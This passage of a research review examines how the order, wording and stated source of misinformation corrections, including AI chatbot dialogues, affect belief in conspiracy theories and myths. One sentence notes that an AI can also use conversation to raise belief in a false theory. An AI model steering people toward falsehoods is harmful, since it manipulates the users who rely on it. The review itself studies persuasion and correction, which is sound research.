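In the climate articles, the fact-first version did better on only one question, which asked what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The corrections gave the figure as 97%. Fact-first readers estimated 89% on average, and myth-first readers estimated 77%. The gap is fairly large, but it concerns memory of a single number. The researchers suggest that a striking fact may be more effective when it comes first. They tried to check the result with the online course, but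 its four lectures dealt with other myths. Its students also started with an average score of 4.31 out of 5, which left little room for either layout to raise it.

The myth-first advantage in the last experiment is more relevant to belief in the falsehood. The reported statistics imply that, after one to three weeks, myth-first corrections lowered belief by about 23 points on a 0 to 100 scale and fact-first corrections by about 18. The Bayes factor for a difference was 3.6, which is moderate evidence. Layout accounted for about 2% of the relevant variation in ratings. The figure rose to 28% when the analysis included ratings of myths that people had not seen corrected, so whether people got a correction mattered far more than how it was arranged.

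Swire-Thompson and colleagues also tested corrections that left out the myth. For the myth that alcohol helps people sleep, the correction said only that alcohol harms sleep and explained why. After one to three weeks, these corrections worked about as well as those that stated the myth first, with a Bayes factor of 8 in favour of no difference.

In another version, people read three corrected myths about a topic without the three true statements that normally went with them. Their belief in the myths fell just as much. But when later asked about the true statements, they believed them less than people who had read nothing on the topic. They had seen only false claims about, say, hypnotism, and may have assumed that the next claim would be false too. This resembles the loss of trust in true statements in the Slovak experiments and suggests that the mix of true and false claims may matter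 more than their order.

#### The truth sandwich

Some communication experts recommend a compromise called the truth sandwich, which states a fact, then the myth, then another fact. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Butler and Rapp, 2025) compared it with a correction that gave the myth before the facts. The two experiments had 1,046 participants and used claims about cancer.

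The two versions gave readers the same facts in almost the same words, so comparing them isolates the effect of order about as well as a written correction allows. For the claim that sharks don't get cancer, the myth-first version began with the myth, said that a book had popularised it, and then cited a professor who had shown that sharks get many kinds of cancer. The truth sandwich moved the sentence about the professor to the top.

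Both layouts lowered belief substantially, and the truth sandwich had no advantage either immediately or after two weeks. The researchers had predicted before collecting data that the layouts would be equivalent. *Supplementary Materials for Truth Sandwich* reports a separate analysis of the third of participants most sympathetic to alternative medicine, who are more likely to believe such claims. The Bayes factors for this group favoured no effect of layout by about 12 to 1 in both experiments. That is much stronger evidence than the factor of 2.5 from the earlier experiment with 99 people, although a Bayes factor doesn't measure how large a difference the data can exclude.

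Time made more difference than layout in this group. After two weeks, both corrections still lowered belief in the claims, but neither significantly changed answers to practical questions, such as whether a relative with cancer should avoid sugar.

#### Asking the question first

Health agencies often present a myth as a question, without asserting it, and then answer it, as in "Will the new COVID-19 vaccine alter your DNA?" followed by "No". *COVID-19 myth-busting* (Challenger, Sumner and Bott, 2022) compared this layout with fact-only and fact-first layouts, using 11 myths and a British sample. All three lowered belief in the myths, both immediately and among the 1,291 people retested at least six days later.

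The layouts differed in effect only for myths people had initially believed strongly. Immediately after reading, the question-and-answer and fact-first layouts worked slightly better than giving the fact alone. After the delay, question-and-answer worked slightly better than fact-first. This fits the advantage of myth-first corrections after a delay, because a question also brings the claim to mind before people read the fact. But questions may hold people's attention better than statements, and the study had no myth-first group, so order may not explain the difference.

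The fact-first layout in this study followed the published guidance of the time, but the evidence for that guidance is thin. When researchers find a difference between the layouts in belief in the myth itself after a delay, it tends to favour putting the myth first. The difference is small enough that a writer could reasonably choose whichever layout reads better.

### How large the differences are

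The table shows the main results on a common scale. Several figures are conversions or estimates from published statistics, and the studies used different claims and populations, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

| Change in order | Time from the messages to the final rating | Gap in final belief (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Defence evidence last instead of prosecution evidence last (Engel and colleagues) | None | 15 |
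| "False" tag just after a headline instead of just before (Brashier and colleagues) | One week | 5.5 |
| Refutation after a war claim instead of just before (Priesol and colleagues) | Two weeks | 1.6, possibly chance |
| Refutation after a war claim instead of two weeks before people rate it (Priesol and colleagues) | Two weeks after the refutation | About 6 |
| Myth-first instead of fact-first (Swire-Thompson and colleagues) | One to three weeks | About 5 |

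The mock trial, in which both sides had several strong arguments, produced the largest order effect. The belief-adjustment model predicts this because the size of the effect depends on the product of the two messages' strengths. In the other experiments, most corrections answered a claim or headline that came with little evidence. A persuasive falsehood followed by a persuasive correction could produce a larger order effect, so AI systems that can argue well for either side are an important case.

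Myth-first and fact-first corrections showed no detectable difference when people answered immediately, and differed only after a week or more. An experiment that ends right after the correction can therefore make the two orders look equivalent even if people will remember one better. Dai and colleagues did find an immediate difference, but it was in recall.

A five-point gap also matters less when the correction has a larger effect. The gap was the difference between some benefit and none for a one-word tag, but about a fifth of the benefit for a 65-word explanation. People who read the less effective version of the explanation therefore still ended up much closer to the truth than people who read no correction.

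Maria's correction came after the newsletter, so if these results apply to her and Daniel, she should have ended slightly below him. She ended ten points above him, which means order probably doesn't explain the gap. The blunter wording of her correction is a more likely explanation.

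## How far do AI dialogues move false beliefs, and for how long?

Most of the corrections described so far were fixed texts. In experiments with AI dialogues, a few minutes of conversation lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by about 7 to 17 points on a 0-to-100 scale. In the best-known study, the drop lasted at least two months, but most participants still rated the theory at 50 or above.

### Three rounds with a chatbot

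Many later experiments copy the procedure in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Each participant described a conspiracy theory, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into a statement called the focal belief, and the participant rated how strongly they believed it. A randomly chosen 60% then talked with the model about that belief. The other 40% talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Afterward, everyone rated the focal belief again.

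Before each conversation about a conspiracy theory, the researchers gave the model the participant's reasons and rating, and instructed it to argue the person out of the belief. The participant's own explanation was the opening message, so the model's first reply addressed the evidence that mattered to that person. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The model's replies often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists. Participants knew they were talking with an AI.

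A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the model made in a sample of these conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. This accuracy isn't guaranteed, since Costello and colleagues later showed that an AI can also use conversation to raise belief in a false theory.

In the first experiment, belief in the focal conspiracy theory fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed it than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). Relative to the starting rating, belief fell by 21% after the dialogue and by 1% in the control group.

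Participants in that experiment had rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before naming their own, and the researchers worried that the list had suggested theories to them. They left it out of the second experiment and changed the question that asked people to name a theory. This time 65% of people endorsed one, compared with 72% before. The dialogue still lowered belief by 12.3 points more than the control conversation did.

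The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month follow-up, average belief changed by 0.03 points, with a confidence interval from about −2.2 to 2.3, which rules out an average rebound of more than about 2 points. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that all of them had returned to their original belief, the estimated effect was still 12.7 points.

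Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell. Average belief in the 15 well-known theories dropped by 3.1 points after the dialogue and rose by 1.6 points in the control group, who had talked about something irrelevant. For the theories that each person believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points after the dialogue and by 3.3 points in the control group. Regression to the mean would predict a drop in the control group, so the dialogue accounts for about 6 of the 9.4 points. Two months later, the difference between the groups was still about 5 points.

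### What a 20% drop leaves behind

On the scale participants used, 50 meant "uncertain" and 75 meant "probably true". Someone who starts at 80 and drops by 20% ends at 64, which is still closer to "probably true" than to "uncertain". In the first experiment, 27% of people who discussed their theory ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group.

An average drop of 20% can also come from very different individual changes. Suppose ten people all start at 80. If each of them drops to 64, the average is 64 and nobody has fallen below the midpoint. If seven stay at 80 and three drop to about 27, the average is again 64, but three people now reject the theory. The real results probably lie in between. More than a quarter of participants crossed the midpoint, but some of them had started just above it.

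The drop was larger among people who had more trust in AI or in institutions. Among those who gave their theory the highest importance rating, the average drop was only 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). The researchers used many such characteristics together to estimate average effects for different kinds of people, which ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points.

This spread isn't evidence that order or framing matters. The participants differed, and they heard different facts because the model responded to each person's own reasons. Each participant had only one conversation, so the experiments can't show how much of the spread comes from the participants and how much from what the AI told them.

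### The corrected data

In 2026, Science issued an expression of concern about the study, which it had published. Journals use these notices to warn readers of a possible problem while they investigate. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the published analysis used different screening criteria from those the article described, and an error in merging code added extraneous rows to the public dataset. These problems made some of the exact figures hard to reproduce. The authors gave Science a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

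On 29 September 2026, the researchers added corrected files to *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), the study's public data archive. After the corrected screening, the first experiment has 748 participants and the second has 1,346, for a total of 2,094, of whom 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The original article reported 774 in the first experiment and 2,190 in total, so the sample shrank by about 4%. The archive's summary still gives an average reduction of about 20% and describes the effect as lasting two months. The figures in points above come from the original analysis and may change slightly.

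The researchers have prepared materials for a correction to the article, including corrected figures and a replacement supplement, but it isn't clear whether Science has published one.

New experiments are better evidence than a reanalysis that an effect would appear again with different people, because a reanalysis can only check the calculations on the original data. Nyhan, the political scientist whose early work made the backfire effect famous, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The article doesn't give their effect sizes. Nyhan also said that journals should rerun authors' data and code before accepting a paper, which could have caught these errors earlier.

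### Conspiracy theories about events in the news

An AI can draw on decades of published rebuttals when arguing about the moon landing, but it has much less to work with a week after an assassination. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested dialogues about the July 2024 shooting that injured Donald Trump at a campaign rally and the September 2025 shooting that killed Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. They ran the experiments within 11 days of each shooting, with 472 people who held conspiratorial views about the first and 1,042 who held such views about the second.

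Half the participants discussed their theory with a version of Gemini, Google's language model, for at least five rounds. A quarter debated cats and dogs with it. The remaining quarter read a list of 15 facts about the shooting. The researchers had checked these facts and cited news organisations such as AP, Fox News and CNN to support them.

| Fall in belief in the person's own theory (0 to 100) | Trump experiment | Kirk experiment |
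|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue compared with unrelated chat | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| AI dialogue compared with fact list | 5.6 | 6.5 |

These drops are about half the size of those in the 2024 study. The AI had less evidence to offer, but the researchers also used different models and selected participants differently. They chose people based on what they wrote about the event instead of requiring a belief rating of at least 50, so some participants' ratings had less room to fall.

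When little was known about Trump's attacker, the model's replies relied less on facts than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. They more often included questions, advice to wait for evidence and recommendations of reliable sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and the replies about him mostly used the same kinds of argument as those about older theories. The dialogue also raised trust in the official explanation of Kirk's death by about 5 points compared with the unrelated chat. It didn't detectably raise such trust for the attack on Trump, which had no clear official explanation at the time.

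In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly told people that he had not been murdered, perhaps because its training data predated his death. Only seven of these conversations involved people in the main analysis, and leaving them out made no real difference to the immediate results. These errors show that an AI meant to correct people's beliefs can itself get a basic fact about a recent event wrong.

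Uneven dropout makes the Trump results less certain. In that experiment, 32 people quit during the dialogue about the shooting, compared with three during the unrelated chat and none while reading the facts. If stubborn believers left, the dialogue would look more effective than it was. The researchers counted everyone who quit as unchanged, and they also recalculated the results under worst-case assumptions. Under those assumptions, the dialogue's advantage over the fact list was no longer certain in the Trump experiment, but it remained in the Kirk experiment for participants' belief in their own theories.

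It is unclear whether the dialogues made people more sceptical of *later* conspiracy theories. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a second would-be assassin. People who had taken part in the dialogue had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people. About a month after the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked participants about a deadly attack on a church in Michigan, and the dialogue had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about it (−0.5 points, 95% confidence interval −3.3 to 2.4). Belief in popular conspiracy theories in general was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was barely significant, and was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

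### Does the conversation itself add anything?

In both of these experiments, a dialogue lowered belief more than a list of facts, but the two also differed in content, so the results don't show that people need a conversation. Everyone given the list read the same 15 facts, whether or not they were relevant to the person's theory. The AI could pick out the relevant facts, explain why they counted against that theory and add arguments that weren't on the list. The list by itself lowered belief by only about 1 point more than a chat about pets did.

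*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. AI dialogues reduced that belief more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong did. But the statement gave no reasons, so the comparison shows the combined benefit of reasons and conversation.

Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, used a more demanding comparison. They recruited 375 people who held misconceptions about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. One group discussed their most strongly held misconception with the language model Claude over three rounds. Another read a textbook-style passage on the same subject, and a third chatted with the AI about something neutral. The dialogue lowered belief more than the passage did, both immediately and ten days later. The dialogue and the passage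 still differed in content, since the AI challenged each person's own reasons while the passage addressed the misconception less directly.

To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers have to give people who talk with an AI the same information as people who only read. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, came closest to this in an experiment with 5,432 registered voters just before the 2024 US election. They had GPT-4o write articles refuting rumours about dead people on the voter rolls or voting by non-citizens. Some participants read these articles. Others talked with a scripted chatbot that drew its arguments from the same articles but could also answer questions. The control groups read or talked about unrelated voting topics. Everyone then read real published articles promoting the rumours, so the experiment tested prebunking.

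Taken together, the articles and chatbots lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a 0 to 10 scale, or about 3 points out of 100. Linegar and colleagues had predicted that chatbots would work better, but the articles worked about as well.

That result is suggestive but doesn't show the formats are equivalent. The researchers assigned only about a tenth of participants to the article format because they mainly wanted a precise estimate for the chatbot. Judging from the published standard error, the margin of error on the difference between the formats is roughly 0.3 points, about as large as the whole effect. The experiment could have detected a large advantage for the chatbot over the article, but not a modest one. A scripted chatbot may also offer less than the open conversations in the 2024 study.

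Across these studies, dialogue had the clearest advantages in comparisons where the AI also provided more information, or more relevant information. The only experiment that closely matched the content across conditions found no clear advantage for dialogue in belief about the rumours. I think much of the benefit probably comes from giving people facts that answer their own reasons, which a well-chosen text could sometimes do too. Costello and colleagues also found that the effect persisted under most changes to how the dialogue worked. A direct test would give the facts from each person's conversation, as plain text, to someone else with the same belief and reasons.

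If the conversation adds little, developers could replace it with fixed texts, which would remove much of the variation in how people reach the correction without weakening it much.

### How quickly corrections fade

The lasting effect in the 2024 study is unusual, because ordinary fact-checks tend to lose their effect within weeks. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people in which fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effects had largely disappeared within two weeks. In the second experiment, the researchers randomly varied the delay and sent some people "accuracy reminders", which brought the correction back to mind. The reminders made the effects last significantly longer.

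Eight earlier experiments, with 17,629 people during the 2020 US election campaign, had suggested that the effects of fact-checks last longer. The published article reported that 66% of the initial effect remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers these figures to 49% and 34%. The 34% figure has a confidence interval from −7% to 76%, so the effect could have disappeared or mostly remained. Of the six claims followed for more than two weeks, only one still showed a clear effect, and that effect had barely faded.

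| Correction | Delay | Share of the initial effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks during the 2020 campaign | One week | 49% |
| Fact-checks during the 2020 campaign | More than two weeks | 34%, possibly none |
| AI-written articles and chatbots on election rumours (Linegar and colleagues) | One to three weeks | About 60% |
| AI dialogues on conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | Two months | Nearly all |

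The last row might mean that dialogues produce more durable change. Costello and colleagues suggest that people thought carefully about the AI's arguments and adopted them as their own, which earlier research on persuasion links to lasting effects. But the rows also differ in topic, participants and how researchers measured belief. Politicians keep repeating corrected claims during an election campaign, while a theory about the Kennedy assassination probably gets less reinforcement over two months.

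Corbett and Tangen's experiment allows a fairer comparison because it tracked the effects of a dialogue and a text that addressed the same misconceptions. After two months, the dialogue's advantage had disappeared, though both groups still believed the misconceptions less than the control group did. Each group started with about 125 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest remaining difference. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that conversation makes corrections last longer on every subject.

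### Lower belief without better judgement

A correction could also have a lasting benefit by teaching people to spot other falsehoods. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* tested this with 67 people in sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged whether news items with images were real or fake, discussed them with an AI and judged them again. They then judged new items without the AI.

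Discussing an item with the AI raised accuracy on it by about 21 percentage points. The researchers had first removed the items their system misjudged, so participants were usually getting good advice. But participants did not get better at judging items on their own. Their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they mistook more fake items for real ones.

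The study provides stronger evidence that people learned little than that the AI made them worse. It had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so tiredness or boredom could explain some of the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

This is compatible with the drop in belief in other conspiracy theories after the 2024 dialogues, and with Linegar and colleagues' finding that participants also became more doubtful of election rumours that their article or chatbot hadn't covered. Someone can become more doubtful of conspiracy theories without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. Suppose a person rates ten false theories and ten true claims at 60 each, and after a dialogue rates them all at 50. Their belief in the false theories has fallen, but they are no better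 at telling which claims are true. To measure that skill, researchers have to include both true and false claims.

### Why an endpoint needs a date

Because corrections fade, whether two routes lead to the same belief can depend on when researchers measure it. By Wednesday, Maria's belief had dropped from 70 to 50 and Daniel's from 70 to 40. The table shows three possible outcomes by the following month.

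| What happens to the corrections | Maria | Daniel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each person's drop fades | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Both corrections fade completely | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Only Daniel's correction fades | 50 | 70 | 20 |

When the effects of both corrections fade at the same rate, the gap between Maria and Daniel shrinks even though neither has learned anything more. If the effects fade completely, the two agree again, but only because both have returned to the false belief. Researchers who find that beliefs end up equal after a long delay therefore need a control group that received no correction, like the one Corbett and Tangen used.

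Fading widens the difference in beliefs between routes when one version of a correction is easier to remember, as in the last row. This may be why Swire-Thompson and colleagues found an advantage for short myth-first corrections only after a delay. Reminders could have the same effect, since two people who have identical conversations with a chatbot may end up with different beliefs if only one of them later sees a reminder.

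Researchers also have to specify which event they are counting the delay from. Daniel spoke to the chatbot on Monday and Maria on Tuesday, so on Wednesday his correction was two days old and hers was one. Researchers could instead test each person two days after the correction, but then Daniel would have read the newsletter one day earlier and Maria three days earlier. When two people see the falsehood and the correction in opposite orders, no choice of test dates can make each message the same age for both people. Testing at several delays helps, because a difference that comes only from an extra day of forgetting should become small once both messages are weeks old.

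## Does the wording, tone or stated source of a correction change the result?

Changing a correction's wording or tone usually makes little difference if the facts stay the same. What people hear about the source can matter more, especially if they hear that it favours their political opponents. The evidence on tone makes it look doubtful that the bluntness of Maria's chatbot caused the ten-point gap between her and Daniel, although bluntness had seemed the most likely cause once order was ruled out.

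### Blunt and polite corrections

In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021) showed 2,228 Americans up to 28 headlines, half of them fabricated, and asked whether they would share each one on social media. Once someone agreed to share a fabricated headline, as 1,589 people did, the researchers asked them to imagine getting a public reply correcting them. The blunt reply began, "No way do I believe this article—it's definitely not true." The hedged one began, "I'm not sure about this article—it might not be true." Each then linked to Snopes, a fact-checking site, and said either that the headline was false or that it came from a website that deliberately makes up stories.

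Participants found the hedged reply politer and less aggressive, but it didn't significantly change how many people would answer it or how much they said their belief in the headline had changed. On a five-step scale from "much more accurate than initially thought" to "much less accurate", the average answer was about half a step towards doubt. Judging by the published statistics, the gap between blunt and hedged replies is unlikely to be more than about 0.15 steps. A gap of that size would be small in absolute terms, but more than a quarter of the change people reported. Martel and colleagues warn readers not to treat their result as evidence that style makes no difference.

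The replies differed in confidence as well as tone, because one included the words "I'm not sure." A hedged correction should be slightly weaker evidence, but this probably mattered little here because both replies cited Snopes, and a stranger's confidence adds little to a professional fact-check.

Firmer evidence comes from research on storytelling. Science communicators often advise fact-checkers to tell stories, on the theory that people remember them better and argue with them less. *You don't have to tell a story!* (Ecker, Butler and Hamby, 2020) tested this advice in three experiments with 2,279 people. In the first, participants read news reports containing a false claim, such as that arson had caused a wildfire. The plain correction said that investigators had traced the fire to a rotten power pole. The narrative version followed a fire chief who inspected the scene, noticed the rot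 and worked out what had happened. Readers in a pilot study found the narrative versions more vivid but about as informative, so the two corrections differed almost only in framing.

Both corrections greatly reduced reliance on the false cause, and the format made no detectable difference, with Bayes factors favouring no difference by about 12 to 1 immediately and 18 to 1 after two days. The second experiment corrected real myths, such as that stress causes stomach ulcers. One correction summarised the evidence that a bacterium is the main cause, and the other told how a scientist drank a broth of the bacteria to prove it. Both reduced belief in the myths by about the same amount, with Bayes factors of about 17 to 1 for no difference. The stories seemed to do very slightly better when people answered questions about what followed from the myth, such as whether patients should avoid stress.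 The evidence for no difference was weaker on these questions, at about 4 to 1 immediately and 10 to 1 after two days. The third experiment used controversial claims, which people might have more reason to resist, and stories again had no advantage.

### Removing one feature of an AI dialogue at a time

An AI dialogue gives people facts, but also long, polite answers from a partner that seems neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues changed such features one at a time to see which were necessary for changing beliefs. They randomly assigned 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory to eight versions of a dialogue with GPT-4.

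| Version | What the researchers changed | Did it substantially weaken the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the AI argued against the belief with reasons and evidence | |
| Overt | They told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | No |
| Adversarial | They presented the exchange as a debate | No |
| Just-the-Facts | They told the AI to inform people without trying to persuade them | No |
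| Concise | They told the AI to be brief, which roughly halved the length of its replies | No |
| No Facts | They told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning | Yes |
| Abstracted Summary | They left the participant's own evidence out of the statement that the participant rated | No |
| Belief-First | They asked participants to rate the belief before describing the evidence for it | No |

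The overt and adversarial versions are the cleanest tests of framing, because the researchers changed what they told participants about the exchange but kept the AI's task the same. In the last two versions, they checked whether the effect came from how they measured belief.

In the No Facts version, the AI still told people that their theory was false and could use any persuasive technique except evidence or argument. Costello and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that this had no effect on belief, but in the latest version they describe the effect as substantially reduced. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found something similar with 1,224 Americans in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Some participants read a statement that others had identified their belief as a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterargument. A factual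 dialogue lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this statement did (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 12.1) and by 13.1 points more than an unrelated chat did. Compared with the unrelated chat, then, the statement alone lowered belief by only about 4 points.

In their second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, Costello and colleagues replaced the dialogue with a single message tailored to each person's belief. The effect persisted here too, which supports the idea that people benefit mainly from facts that answer their own reasons.

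These results don't rule out an effect of framing. Apart from the baseline, each version in the first experiment had 127 to 164 participants, and the researchers planned for an 80% chance of detecting a change that halved the dialogue's effect. A study planned this way has a margin of error of about 70% of the difference it is designed to detect, or 35% of the whole effect. The dialogues in the 2024 study lowered belief by 12 to 17 points, so for an effect of that size the margin would be 4 to 6 points. Telling people that an AI wants to change their minds could therefore weaken the effect by several points, about as much as moving a "false" tag from after a headline to before it, without producing a significant result.

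The researchers also had a language model rate each conversation on 16 persuasive strategies. Belief fell further in conversations with more factual argument, but not in those with more storytelling, rapport or empathy. This correlation doesn't show that factual argument caused the larger drop, because someone whose belief rests on a checkable claim may both draw more factual replies from the AI and be easier to persuade.

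*Dialogues on Democracy* tested a form of emphasis framing. Hopkins and colleagues had an AI fact-check Republicans' claims about fraud in the 2020 election, and tailored its arguments either to information about the claim or to the person's values. The effects of the two versions didn't differ significantly. If the 1,802 participants were split evenly among the study's four groups, and their ratings varied about as much as in similar experiments, a difference of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone undetected.

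Wording can also affect what people believe before they hear any arguments. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), the researchers worded each topic either favourably or unfavourably. On two topics, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs, people who saw the favourable wording gave more supportive initial ratings. The wording had no significant effect on how much their ratings then changed. If wording shifts only the initial ratings, the gap between the two groups remains at the end.

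### When people think the AI is human

Some researchers have suggested that AI corrections work because people see a machine as neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* by telling some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". GPT-4o wrote all the replies, in either a neutral or a more human-sounding style. Each of the 955 participants believed either a conspiracy theory or another claim that most experts reject.

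Belief fell by about 10 points for the conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. The Bayes factor was about 518,000 in favour of a simple model that ignored both, over one containing the label, the style and all their interactions. Because Bayes factors penalise models for unnecessary terms, the size of this one doesn't show how small any effect of the label alone must be.

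The other published figures allow a rough estimate of the margin of error for the label's effect. It should be about 2.4 points, the same as for the difference between the two kinds of belief, because the label divided the same participants into two groups of similar size. Together with the non-significant result (p > 0.25), this makes a difference of much more than 4 points unlikely. A 3-point difference remains possible, which would be a large share of a 5- to 10-point effect. The deception was also imperfect. Of the people told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described their partner in human terms, but 21% suspected an AI.

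Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that the stated source of a correction changed its effect. They recruited 554 people in the US and UK who disliked COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. The same model wrote every reply under the same instructions. Belief fell by about 7 points when participants knew that their partner was an AI, and by 5.9 points more than that (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2) when they thought it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected people to be more open to an AI.

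Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for about 3.9 of the 5.9 points. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have judged their partner more neutral because it had persuaded them. Ballot and colleagues also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, perhaps a third of those given the human label. Those who remained may have been more trusting than the people in the AI group, where nobody was excluded for this reason.

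These two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a true advantage of about 3 points for the human label would be compatible with both. The advantage may also be larger for health, where people have more at stake. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people had also become warier of chatbots by the time of their study.

### Warning people that the AI is biased

The clearest evidence that framing can weaken an AI's corrections comes from *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person saw one of four screens, then discussed the misconception with ChatGPT for three rounds. The first screen was blank. The second had a neutral statement that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to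 make them balanced. The third had a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party the participant opposed. The fourth had a similar warning and facts about the political ties of Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, along with a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

Agreement with the misconception, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen, 0.93 after the simpler partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one about Altman. The simpler warning therefore reduced the effect by 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%). The stronger one reduced it by 28% (16% to 40%), or about 8.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34% abandoned it completely after the blank screen and 22% after the stronger warning.

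The even-handed warning made almost no difference. In the regression tables of an earlier version, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), it reduced the effect by 0.026 points on the 0 to 4 scale, with a standard error of 0.089, so a reduction of more than about 0.2 points, or a sixth of the effect, is unlikely. Telling people that an AI makes mistakes seems to reduce its persuasiveness much less than telling them that it is on the other side.

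DiGiuseppe and Robison also examined what participants wrote. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, and showed little sign of simply dismissing it. Even so, almost three-quarters of the correction's effect remained.

### Saying how accurate a fact-checker is

Information about a source can also make a correction more effective. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 1,372 people in total. Participants read a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to its lowest level in 50 years. An automated fact-checker then said that gun ownership hadn't changed, so it couldn't explain the fall in crime. In the second study, the researchers told participants that the fact-checker was either 67% or 97% accurate.

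When people heard the lower accuracy figure, those whose views on gun control fitted the false claim were more likely to keep believing it. This tendency was weaker when they heard the higher figure.

A perfectly rational person would show the same pattern. Suppose a supporter of gun control gives the claim a probability of 80% and an opponent gives it 20%. If the fact-checker is right 67% of the time about both true and false claims, a verdict of "false" divides both people's odds that the claim is true by about 2. If it is right 97% of the time, the verdict divides them by about 32.

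| Stated accuracy | Supporter's final belief | Opponent's final belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 66% | 11% | 55 points |
| 97% | 11% | 1% | 10 points |

With the less accurate fact-checker, prior beliefs should still matter a great deal. With the more accurate one, they should matter much less.

The way an AI argues may also affect its credibility. *AI Claims Authority* (Chen, Dai and Mou, 2026) compared corrections that relied on evidence with corrections that relied on authority, and attributed them to an AI, a human or both. Participants found an AI less credible when it appealed to authority, but the effect was weaker among people who already saw machines as objective or had more authoritarian personalities. The researchers measured credibility, so the experiment doesn't show how much the corrections changed beliefs. The two kinds of correction also differ in content, because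 evidence gives readers something they can check.

### Can trust explain these results?

One way to reconcile these results is that the wording around the facts matters little, but anything that changes trust in the source changes how much the facts count. Maria and Daniel show how this could work. Both started at 70, and suppose the chatbot's facts would have lowered their belief to 30 if they had been certain it was reliable. Suppose also that an unreliable chatbot's answer would have told them nothing. If Daniel was 75% confident that the chatbot was reliable, he should end at 40:

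0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 40

If Maria was only 50% confident, she should end at 50. The difference in trust would reduce the effect of the correction by a third, within the range DiGiuseppe and Robison found for their stronger warning. A blunt tone would have a similar effect only if it damaged trust about as much as that warning did, and Martel and colleagues found no evidence that it does.

The explanation broadly fits the results. Corrections told as stories worked as well as plain facts, and neither format gave people an obvious reason to trust it more. Partisan warnings made people see ChatGPT as biased, and its corrections became less effective. In Ballot and colleagues' study, the partner that seemed more neutral was also more persuasive.

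Some results fit less well with the idea that labels change belief by changing trust. In Spearing and colleagues' experiment, a warning lowered readers' trust in AI-generated information but didn't noticeably reduce the influence of ChatGPT's misleading article. The dialogue also worked on people who had been told that an AI would try to change their minds, even though this gave them a reason to be suspicious. The explanation also becomes circular if researchers decide that a label affected trust only after seeing that it affected belief. A better test would measure trust after the warning but before the conversation, then check whether the people whose trust fell most also learned least.

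### Reasonable and unreasonable distrust

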